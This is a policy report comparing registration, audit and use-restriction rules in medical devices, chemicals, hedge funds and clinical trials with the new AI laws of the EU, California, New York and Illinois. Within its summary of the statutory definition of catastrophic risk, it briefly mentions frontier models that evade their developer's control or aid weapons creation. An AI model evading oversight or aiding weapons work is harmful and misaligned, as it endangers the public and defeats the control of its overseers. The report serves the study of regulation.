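# Registration, third-party audit and use restrictions for AI: lessons from product safety and finance, and whether one instrument can address both consumer and catastrophic harm

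## The three instruments and the two kinds of harm

Governments have long controlled risky products and financial firms by requiring registration and outside audits, and by limiting who may use a product and for what. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states wrote the same instruments into laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Some provisions address everyday harm to consumers and workers, such as a hiring program rejecting qualified people. Others address rare disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. Whether one instrument can address both depends on how it works and how the two harms differ.

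The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, ties many of its duties to the field in which a system is used, such as law enforcement. The US state laws apply more narrowly to "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. It was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026); enforcement starts on 1 January 2027. The Illinois Artificial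 Intelligence Safety Measures Act followed on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

### Registration, audit and use restriction

A registration duty is a legal duty to give an authority specified information about a firm, product or use, without waiting for its approval. Licensing, or approval, forbids an activity or product until an authority has assessed and approved it, and the authority can refuse even if the firm's paperwork is in order.

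Registration can still carry serious penalties. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and a wilful breach can bring five years in prison. The department does not decide whether they are fit for the work. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article on proposals for regulating AI in the United States, warn that regulators blur the terms "registration" and "licensing", so that some "registration" schemes function as licensing. New York's law resembles licensing in that a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statute lists names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents and does not require proof that the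 model is safe.

A third-party audit is an examination by a body outside the firm that reports whether a stated standard has been met. For example, the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. It also prohibits the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result.

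Government inspectors are public officials who can demand access by law, and their findings can lead directly to an order or a fine. An auditor is usually a private body that the firm chooses and pays, and it produces a report. This reliance on private bodies is much of the appeal of audits for a state with few technical staff. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends third-party audits under government oversight because they let officials verify industry's claims without a drastic increase in the state's capacity.

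How much an audit reveals depends on the standard the auditor applies. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a firm did what the law or its own plan requires. In an adequacy audit, the auditor checks whether the firm's practices are enough to keep the risk acceptable. Illinois requires a compliance audit, with an assessment of internal controls. A developer with a weak safety plan could follow it fully and do well in a compliance audit, at least on that point.

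A use restriction bans or sets conditions on certain uses, users or ways of supplying a product that is otherwise legal. For example, a rule that pharmacists may sell a drug only on prescription is a use restriction, whereas an order to take the drug off the market is a product ban. The difference is one of degree, because conditions that rule out every use anyone would pay for amount to a ban.

In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that non-scientist students, after an hour with chatbots, had obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to make them. Guha and colleagues record that such reports contributed to proposals for nearly all of these measures. One proposal was to stop the development of large language models, which would be a product ban. Another was to restrict open models (those anyone can download) above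 a certain capability, which would limit one way of supplying the product. Others were compulsory registration, with penalties for unregistered use, and licences to operate the models. The same fear lay behind all these measures, but they differ greatly in what they cost a firm and in what they let a government see or stop.

### Consumer harm and catastrophic harm

Two hypothetical firms illustrate the two kinds of harm. The first is a small company that sells 400 employers a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs. If each employer receives 500 applications a year, the tool scores 200,000, and a flaw that unfairly rejects one in a hundred causes 2,000 wrongful rejections a year. The second firm has trained a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations and offers it to the public. In almost any year nothing disastrous follows, but in a bad year one misuse of the model might kill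 thousands of people.

The CV tool causes consumer harm and the frontier model threatens catastrophic harm. Four features separate them.

| | Consumer harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Frequent enough to count | Improbable in any one year, perhaps without precedent |
| Size | Limited for each person, though the total can be large | Very large in one event, and beyond the responsible firm's means to compensate |
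| Traceability | Falls on identifiable people, whom records can link to the product | May fall on a whole population, by a path that runs through other people's acts |
| Reversibility | Correction or compensation is usually possible | Often irreversible |

Consumer and catastrophic harm are two ends of a range, and many AI harms fall between them. Guha and colleagues' list includes job losses, carbon emissions, surveillance and the concentration of industrial power.

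The state laws define catastrophic *risk* and put numbers on it. The full wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or releases it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things in it:

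- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definition and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property loss. Illinois also uses the definition. Levi and colleagues give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended statute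 sets it at 50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two texts, confirms that New York and California now use the same definition.

The statutory category does not exactly match catastrophic harm as defined in the table. It is broad in some respects. A serious transport accident can kill fifty people, and the richest technology companies could pay a billion dollars. The definition does not require the harm to be irreversible, and it sets no probability for "foreseeable and material". In other respects the category is narrow. The CV tool could cost applicants more than a billion dollars in wages over the years and still fall outside it, because those losses build up one rejection at a time and the tool is not a frontier model. A disaster caused by a model below the computing threshold would also fall outside it. California's legislature acknowledged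 in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

### Why a state acts before harm occurs

The alternative to all three instruments is to wait for harm and let the victims sue. If a firm must pay for the damage it does, it has a reason to take care, and the state need not tell it how. The standard account of when this works is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He argues that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on four things: whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

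A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses the first two compactly. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident causes. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Let y be the firm's assets and q the probability that someone sues over the harm. The firm will minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), since it pays only when sued and cannot pay more than it has. Whenever q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm takes too little care.

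A catastrophe caused by a frontier model could cost more than its developer can pay. Suppose, using invented figures whose ratios are all that matter, that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the developer has $10 billion in assets, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly probability from 0.10% to 0.05%. The safeguard is worth buying because it saves society an expected $50 million a year. But it saves the developer only an expected $5 million a year, so fear of lawsuits alone will not make the developer buy it. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists the usual responses, including minimum asset requirements and safety regulation.

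With the CV tool, the problem is that q is low. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the difference, and the loss may be smaller than a lawyer's bill. Suppose a repair costs $300,000 a year and would spare 2,000 people a loss of $1,000 each. If one victim in fifty sues, the vendor expects to pay $40,000 and leaves the flaw alone. Shavell shows that courts can restore the incentive within liability law by multiplying damages by 1/q, here fifty, so that the few who sue make the vendor pay for everyone's loss. This doesn't help with the frontier model, because its developer could not pay even the original damages. It also fails when a vendor is too small to pay the larger award, so inability to pay can be a problem for consumer harm as well as catastrophes.

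It is harder to say who knows more about the risk. In Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the average and must set one standard for all. Safer firms then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. By that reasoning, the frontier developer should be a candidate for liability because it knows far more about the model than any official, although its ability to pay suggests the opposite. The CV tool's case favours regulation, because lawsuits work well when victims can see how the harm came about, and a single applicant cannot see a pattern that shows only across thousands of decisions. Registration and audit make both conclusions less certain, because they can move knowledge from the firm to the state, and the regulator in Shavell's model had no such means.

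Lawsuits are cheaper to administer than regulation when harm is rare, because regulation costs money every year and lawsuits cost nothing until harm occurs. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, controls very improbable events more effectively. This is a real objection to regulating catastrophic risk in advance. It is much weaker where the harm would far exceed the firm's assets, because the administrative savings are worth little if liability gives the firm only a tenth of the proper incentive to prevent harm. The cost of regulation is still a good reason to keep the number of regulated firms small.

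The state can use both methods, and Shavell finds that this is often best. The threat of suits pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the legal minimum, so the regulator can set that minimum lower. This benefit disappears when q or y is very low, and safety then depends entirely on the regulatory standard. This is roughly the case for the largest AI catastrophes. New York's statute combines the methods. It gives private parties no right to sue over breaches of the statute itself but leaves their remedies under other law intact.

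### Regulatory mismatch and value conflict

An argument for acting before harm occurs does not by itself justify any particular rule. Guha and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI rule can go wrong. In a regulatory mismatch, the rule does not reduce the harm it was meant to reduce. In a value conflict, serving one regulatory aim sets back another.

Hiring offers a good example of mismatch. US guidance treats a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80% of the majority's as evidence of discrimination. A CV tool that passes 50% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 70%, so it fails. Companies commonly fix the ratio by deleting the data fields that correlate most with sex or race. If one of those fields was also the best predictor of job performance, the tool now meets the 80% rule but judges everyone less accurately.

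The article's example of catastrophic harm is the MIT report. Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and argued that limiting language models would do little against bioweapons if people could find the same knowledge with a search. That finding is dated, because it concerned the models of 2023 and far more capable ones have appeared since. Their test of how much a model adds to what people can already get is still relevant, and the state laws include a version of it by excluding publicly accessible information.

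Value conflict arises even when a rule works as intended. Checking whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law discourages collecting. US federal agencies faced this problem when they were required by presidential order to assess racial equity in their programmes, and 21 of 25 reported that gaps in their data hindered the assessment.

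Both concepts apply when one instrument has to protect consumers and prevent catastrophes. A registration requirement based on training compute would cover the frontier model but miss the CV tool. This is a mismatch for consumer harm, which lawmakers can fix by adding a second trigger (the fact that brings a firm or system under a duty), such as use in hiring. The two aims would conflict, and another trigger would not help, if the registration also had to be public so that job applicants could consult it and the published details helped an attacker steal or misuse the frontier model.

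## Registration duties in product safety and finance

Lawmakers decide seven parts of a registration duty: what triggers it, who or what registers, what the entry contains, who can read it, how often the firm updates it, what penalty follows a breach, and whether the firm may sell anything before it registers. A trigger that covers frontier models but misses CV tools is wrong for consumer harm, and publishing security details would let the wrong people read them. US rules on medical devices, EU rules on chemicals and US rules on investment advisers settle these seven points differently.

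| | Medical devices (US) | Chemicals (EU) | Investment advisers (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what registers | The manufacturer, which also lists its devices | Each substance, through its maker or importer | The advisory firm, on behalf of all its funds |
| Trigger | Putting a device on the market | One tonne a year | Number of clients and assets managed |
| Content | The firm's sites and products | Data on hazards and uses, increasing with tonnage | Owners, clients, conflicts of interest, disciplinary record |
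| Who may see it | The public | The public, except for business secrets | The public |
| Updating | Yearly | When the facts change | Yearly, and sooner for some changes |
| Penalty | Federal enforcement, including seizure | Set by each member state | SEC enforcement; lying on the form is a crime |
| Sale barred without it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for firms above the threshold |

### Three designs

A company that makes medical devices for the US market must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and list each device before selling it. As Guha and colleagues describe, the company's other duties depend on how much harm the device could do. The lowest-risk devices face only "general controls" after they reach the market. For riskier ones, the FDA can require approval before sale, factory inspections and continued surveillance after sale. Registration is therefore a large part of what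 the FDA requires for a tongue depressor, but a minor step compared with the approval process for a pacemaker.

All registered manufacturers and importers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA publishes the reports. The register makes these reports usable by letting the agency check, for example, whether five hospitals' reports of a failing pump concern the same model, and which company to call.

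The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires much more information in the entry itself. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must file a dossier with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), a rule the regulation calls "no data, no market". From 10 tonnes the company must add a chemical safety report, and at 100 tonnes and again at 1,000 it must provide longer and costlier toxicity studies. More tonnes usually mean more people exposed, but volume is a poor guide to toxicity, and a company can make 900 kilograms a year of a very poisonous substance without registering it. ECHA checks that a dossier is complete before issuing a registration number, but it examines the quality of the data later and only for some dossiers, so a company can reach the market with weak studies.

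Registration of investment advisers relies more on publicity. Advisers file a public document, Form ADV, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describing their clients, managers, accounting practices, conflicts of interest and past offences. *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (Honigsberg, 2019) calls much of this a "comply-or-explain" system, because advisers may keep a conflict of interest if they disclose it. Of the advisers that filed between 2001 and 2015, 21% disclosed a crime or regulatory infraction, and 28% disclosed that they had no annual audit by an independent accountant. Full registration also brings compliance duties and SEC inspections, which reached 11% to 18% of advisers each year from 2004 to 2015. Form ADV does not cover a fund's performance or holdings, but larger advisers now report portfolio data on the confidential Form PF.

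Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, offer an unusually good test of registration because the law changed three times in seven years. An adviser with fewer than 15 clients did not have to register, and it could count a whole fund as one client. In December 2004 the SEC adopted a rule that made advisers count each investor in the fund instead, with a registration deadline of 1 February 2006. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in June 2006, and advisers could then withdraw their registrations. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress restored the registration requirement in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC adopted the detailed rules in June 2011.

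Many people expected the 2004 rule to fail. Alan Greenspan, who led the US central bank at the time, doubted that the SEC would detect irregularities and told Congress that any it did find would be "of mainly historic interest" (quoted in Dimmock and Gerken, 2013, *Mandatory Registration and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds*).

Registration could reduce harm in three ways. The regulator learns which firms exist and what they do. Firms may behave better because others can see them. Customers, journalists and campaigners may act on what they read in the register. The evidence for these effects varies considerably in strength.

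### What the regulator learns

Registers do bring unknown firms into view. Of the 1,022 advisers in Dimmock and Gerken's sample, 395 registered in response to the 2004 rule. In the year after the rule, the SEC examined 321 hedge fund advisers, sent letters about deficiencies to 294 of them and uncovered 23 cases of fraud. The SEC may have picked advisers it already suspected, so 23 in 321 is not a fraud rate for the industry. But before the rule it could inspect an unregistered adviser only if it had some reason to suspect fraud. In chemicals, companies filed nearly 90,000 registrations in the ten years that REACH allowed for substances already on the market, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*

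Some firms avoid registering. The 2004 rule exempted funds that locked up investors' money for at least two years, and Dimmock and Gerken cite research finding that 2% of offshore funds and 0.5% of domestic ones seem to have changed their lock-ups to escape it. Other advisers ignored the rule, and nobody can count them from the register. Regulators need inspectors to find such firms. In Europe, inspectors made 2,603 targeted checks on imports for breaches of REACH's registration, restriction and authorisation rules. EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission platform for industry, reports that inspectors kept some non-compliant goods off the market by catching them before customs release.

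The larger problem for REACH is incomplete dossiers. In 2018 ECHA checked 286 registrations and asked for more safety information in 211 of them, almost three-quarters, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation. The missing information included data that authorities need to tell whether a substance causes cancer or builds up in the body. ECHA concentrated on substances of potential concern, so the typical dossier may be more complete.

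Checking all the dossiers would take decades at the current rate. ECHA has so far checked 16,100, or 23.5% of those submitted, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. But it chooses its targets sensibly. By the end of 2025 it had checked more than 30% of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes a year or more, ChemLinked reports. That year it also checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left the joint filing for their substance and filed alone, and found almost all of them non-compliant. Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, checks far fewer dossiers. Its regulator completed 13 checks in 2025 and issued draft decisions in six, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*.

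Dossiers have improved over the past five years, according to an ECHA review summarised in EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*. The review also found that companies are slow to update their registrations (SpecialChem, *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, 2026). A regulator with such a register has a good list of firms and substances, but it can't assume that the safety data are complete or current.

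### Whether visible firms behave better

Researchers look for suspicious patterns, or "flags", in the monthly returns that hedge funds report, because they can't see what a fund's honest returns would have been. The number of frauds the SEC detects is not a reliable measure, since inspectors who look harder find more fraud even when there is less of it. A fund with many tiny gains and hardly any tiny losses has probably reported some small losses as gains. Another flag is a jump in returns every December, when most funds calculate the manager's performance fee.

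Dimmock and Gerken used five flags and compared funds that registered because of the 2004 rule with funds whose advisers had registered earlier. Before the rule, 53.4% of the newly registered funds had at least one flag. That share then fell by 7.3 percentage points, or about one-seventh, relative to the other group. An honest fund has a fair chance of triggering at least one of the five flags, so 53.4% greatly overstates how many funds cheated, but chance alone would not make the share fall in only one group. The published version, *Regulatory Oversight and Return Misreporting by Hedge Funds* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2016), also reports no change among foreign funds exempt from the rule.

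Honigsberg used two flags, the missing small losses and the December jump, and compared the average number of flags per fund in the 30 months before each change in the law with the average in the 30 months after it.

| | Newly registered funds, before and after | Funds registered throughout, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 rule (126 and 235 funds) | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| Dodd-Frank (112 and 569 funds) | 0.39 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.36 |

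Most of the apparent benefit of the 2004 rule comes from a rise in misreporting in the comparison group. Honigsberg found the same trend among foreign funds with no connection to US regulation, which suggests that market conditions raised misreporting everywhere and that the newly registered funds were less affected. The Dodd-Frank result is easier to interpret because the comparison group hardly changed, although nearly all of the fall was in the December flag. Across both rules and several statistical models, registration was associated with 0.21 to 0.35 fewer flags per fund.

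These results do not show that visibility reduced misreporting, because full registration combines publicity with inspections and compliance duties. Dodd-Frank separated them for advisers that ran only private funds and managed less than $150 million in US assets. These advisers had to disclose information on Form ADV but did not face routine inspections or the compliance rules. Their funds went from 0.46 flags to 0.12, much like the fully regulated ones. Honigsberg also compared US advisers just below and just above the $150 million line and found no significant difference in how far misreporting fell, but the comparison covered only 49 funds and could easily have missed a real difference. Dimmock and Gerken found that misreporting fell more at funds near an SEC office and at those whose local examiners knew hedge funds well, which suggests that inspection matters. Publicity alone probably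 reduces misreporting, and inspections seem to reduce it further.

When Honigsberg asked fund staff what had changed, many said that having to disclose publicly whether they followed good practice made them more likely to follow it. Auditor records are consistent with this. Among newly registered funds that already had an auditor, 18% switched after the 2004 rule and 17% after Dodd-Frank, nearly all to one of the four largest accounting firms, while no fund in the comparison groups switched. Misreporting generally fell most at funds that hired or changed auditors. But a manager who had already decided to stop misreporting might also hire or change auditors, so the new auditor may not have caused the drop.

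After the 2004 rule was struck down, 119 of the 395 new registrants in Dimmock and Gerken's sample deregistered, and their funds began to misreport more. Honigsberg found a similar rise, but it disappeared in a comparison with closely matched funds. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from when the rule took effect, because managers chose whether to deregister, and those who planned to overstate their returns had the most reason to leave.

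There is also some evidence from physical safety. Honigsberg cites a 2017 study in which Christensen and colleagues examined mine owners registered with the SEC, who had to start including their safety records in their financial reports. Injuries and safety citations fell afterwards, but so did labour productivity, which suggests the owners gave up some output to improve safety.

Clinical trial registration shows how little a duty to disclose can achieve when nobody enforces it. Companies and universities that test medicines must enter many of their trials in a public US database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results there within a year of a trial's main completion date. Congress made posting mandatory for many trials in 2007, and a rule setting out the duties and penalties took full effect on 18 January 2018. Two years later, an investigation by Science (2020) found that many sponsors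 still ignored the rule. Guha and colleagues cite its finding that almost 55% of a sample of trials were in violation, and add that officials had avoided punishing anyone.

In 2026 the FDA found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies that the duty probably covers, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The FDA's count excludes studies whose results were posted late, which also breaks the rule, so 29.6% is not necessarily an improvement on 55%.

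The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a trial sponsor one year late could owe $3.65 million. As of April 2026 the FDA had never collected a fine. The agency first sends a warning, called a pre-notice, asking the sponsor to correct the breach voluntarily, and can send a formal notice if the sponsor does nothing. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. On 30 March 2026 the agency also sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Two more companies received noncompliance letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

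The few formal notices seem to work. TechTarget describes two, sent to the drug companies Acceleron in 2021 and Ocugen in 2022, and both companies then supplied their results. But a sponsor is very unlikely to receive one.

Hedge funds and drug sponsors probably responded differently because investors can withdraw their money if they dislike what an adviser discloses, whereas patients can't easily penalise a company for an unreported trial. A company that hides a bad result may even gain from it. Honigsberg's figures fit this explanation. After Dodd-Frank, misreporting fell by about 0.50 flags at funds whose advisers had to disclose something awkward, such as a past infraction, and by about 0.16 at the other funds.

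### Whether the public acts on the record

If visibility works by influencing investors, they should treat funds differently depending on what the forms contain. *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 2008) looks for signs of this by matching Form ADV filings from February 2006 to a commercial database. Of the 2,299 matched funds, 368 (16%) had managers or affiliates with past legal or regulatory trouble. These "problem" funds had lower returns and many more conflicts of interest. For instance, over 30% of them had a broker that traded between its own customers and the fund's clients, compared with 2.3% of the others.

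Problem funds also borrowed less. Brown and colleagues infer that lenders already knew about the managers' pasts, in which case the forms gave them little new information. Investors, however, put money into problem funds with good returns as readily as into other funds with good returns. The study can't show whether they didn't know about the trouble or didn't care, and a public register would help only those who didn't know. Because the study compares funds with one another, it also can't show whether registering changed how any fund behaved.

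Dimmock and Gerken found that money flowed into funds after they registered and out of funds that deregistered, and that investors in deregistered funds reacted more sharply to poor performance. Investors seem to have treated registration itself as a good sign, and may not have weighed what advisers disclosed. This still rewards firms for submitting to oversight, but disclosure rules assume that investors read disclosures much more carefully.

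Honigsberg cites a 2012 study, also by Dimmock and Gerken, which used Form ADV to rank investment firms by their risk of fraud. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms ranked riskiest would have escaped more than 40% of the money lost to fraud. This is evidence that the forms could help investors avoid fraud, but it does not show that many investors used them this way.

Campaigners have made more use of the clinical-trials registry. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a public tracker, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials by sponsor and adds up the fines that the government could have imposed. This is possible because each trial's entry includes a completion date, from which anyone can work out when the results were due. Another group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to publish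 its pre-notices and to start fining offenders. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused to impose fines. Outsiders could therefore expose the breaches, but the FDA still decided whether to penalise them.

### Rare disasters

The 2004 hedge fund rule grew out of the 1998 collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a prominent hedge fund, which led the SEC to worry that such funds could endanger the whole financial system. Yet Brown and colleagues class that collapse as a market risk event, distinct from the fraud and misconduct that Form ADV helps to reveal. The rule did not require advisers to disclose their holdings and put no limit on their trading, so an adviser could have answered every question truthfully and still made the same ruinous bets. The rule was therefore poorly suited to preventing systemic collapse, even though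 it seems to have reduced misreporting.

Even a well-aimed rule would have had little detectable effect in studies of this size. Suppose that one adviser in 1,000 causes a disaster each year and that registration halves the risk. Dimmock and Gerken's 395 newly registered advisers, followed for 30 months, would then cause on average about one disaster without registration and half of one with it. The chance of seeing no disaster would be 37% without the rule and 61% with it, so 30 months without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the rule worked. A disaster that spread through the financial system would also hit the comparison group, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The figures for chemicals and clinical trials do not help, because they count missing data and missing results, not injuries.

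A register might still help to prevent a disaster if smaller misconduct gives early warning of it. There were many warnings of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the largest of its kind. Madoff reported only 16 losing months out of 215, an extreme case of the missing small losses that Honigsberg counts as a flag. The SEC received eight complaints from six sources, all but one of them while Madoff was unregistered. It knew that the firm existed, opened two investigations and carried out three examinations, but its staff did not recognise the signs of fraud. The scheme ended only when Madoff confessed in December 2008.

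## Registering AI developers, models and uses

AI registers give officials different information depending on whether they list developers, models or uses. A register of developers shows which companies build powerful models and whom to contact after an incident. A register of models shows what those companies have built, and a register of uses shows where AI affects decisions about people. New York and Illinois register developers. The EU registers certain uses and separately requires developers to notify it of the largest models, while China registers algorithms and services.

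### The 2023 proposal for a national registry

A prominent early proposal for a register of models in the United States came in July 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They wanted developers to tell the government, in confidence, how they had built their large models and what the models could do. They argued that the government needed this basic information before it could choose sensible rules. Under their proposal, anyone who used an unregistered model would face penalties.

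Guha and colleagues warn that registration can turn into licensing, which could happen under this plan. If nobody may use an unregistered model, an official who can delay or refuse registration can keep a model off the market. Their clinical-trials example illustrates a different problem, which is that a registry soon has large gaps if nobody enforces registration. Even a complete list would not make models safer unless officials had the staff and legal powers to act on it.

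The state laws adopted a more modest version of what Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023. They also make filing a condition of doing business, but they register companies instead of models and place the duty on developers, not on their customers. Most information about the models goes into documents that developers publish on their own websites. The EU's notification requirement for large models is closer to the 2023 proposal.

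### Developers: New York and Illinois

New York's register comes from section 1428 of its General Business Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The rule covers development as well as sale, so a company training a model in New York must file before it has a product. The text, the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires four kinds of information:

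- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- its principal owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the government.

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies. A private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the previous five years. A developer with a listed parent need only name owners of at least 50%, and most large listed companies have no such owner. A private developer that listed its shares could therefore report far fewer names to New York. The public would lose little information, because federal securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies.

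Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It also divides the cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares", though the section does not say what the shares are proportional to. This gives the regulator funding from outside the state's general budget, but with so few developers to pay, each share could be substantial.

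A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, counts failure to file the disclosure statement among those violations. Even these sums are small for such companies, but filing names and addresses costs almost nothing, so few developers have much reason to refuse.

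New York has already opened its registration portal. The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body in the Department of Financial Services. A spokesperson would not give details of how the state would act against companies that did not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

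None of the four items concerns the model itself, so the developer does not have to report the model's name, the computing power used to train it, its abilities, its test results or its safeguards. A company with one low-risk chatbot and a company with ten models capable of hacking could file statements that differ only in names and addresses.

Other parts of the law fill some of this gap. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the office a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The register lets the office link these documents to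 a company and a responsible person, much as the FDA's register helps the agency connect reports of failing pumps.

The office could also require a list of models, with the computing power used for each, without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules. Outside experts may help it interpret the information. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks.

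As it stands, the statement probably won't change how developers behave. Honigsberg found that misreporting fell most among hedge funds whose advisers had to disclose something embarrassing, such as a past infraction. New York does not require developers to list past safety incidents, broken commitments or conflicts of interest on its form, so the register would reveal little that could embarrass them.

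Illinois copied most of this design. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also starts on 1 January 2027 and has the same ownership thresholds, daily penalty and published list, but developers must renew every year. The two states will therefore hold nearly the same information about the same few companies. They could also pool the confidential reports needed to interpret it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

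Both registers leave out frontier developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less. In New York these companies must still publish basic reports on their models and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. DIGIT could first hear of such a company through a report that the company has lost control of a model and someone has been hurt.

### Uses: the EU database

The EU bases registration in its database on a system's intended use. Article 49 of the AI Act requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to register itself and the system before selling it for most of the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. The list covers the CV tool from the earlier example, however little computing power the vendor used. AI safety components in products such as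 lifts and medical devices can also be high-risk, but being part of a regulated product does not by itself put them in this database.

The provider must describe the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* also requires the entry to include the countries where the system is available, the declaration that it meets EU requirements and, for most systems, the instructions for use. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider must add the certificate. The provider must keep all of this up to date.

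A rejected applicant could learn from the entry what the CV tool is supposed to do, but not how often it makes mistakes or whether it rejects more women than men. The database also doesn't show which of the 400 employers use the tool, because only public authorities, and those acting for them, must register their own use of a high-risk system. They also file summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights. However, the Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them, and an applicant who learned the product's name could then look it up.

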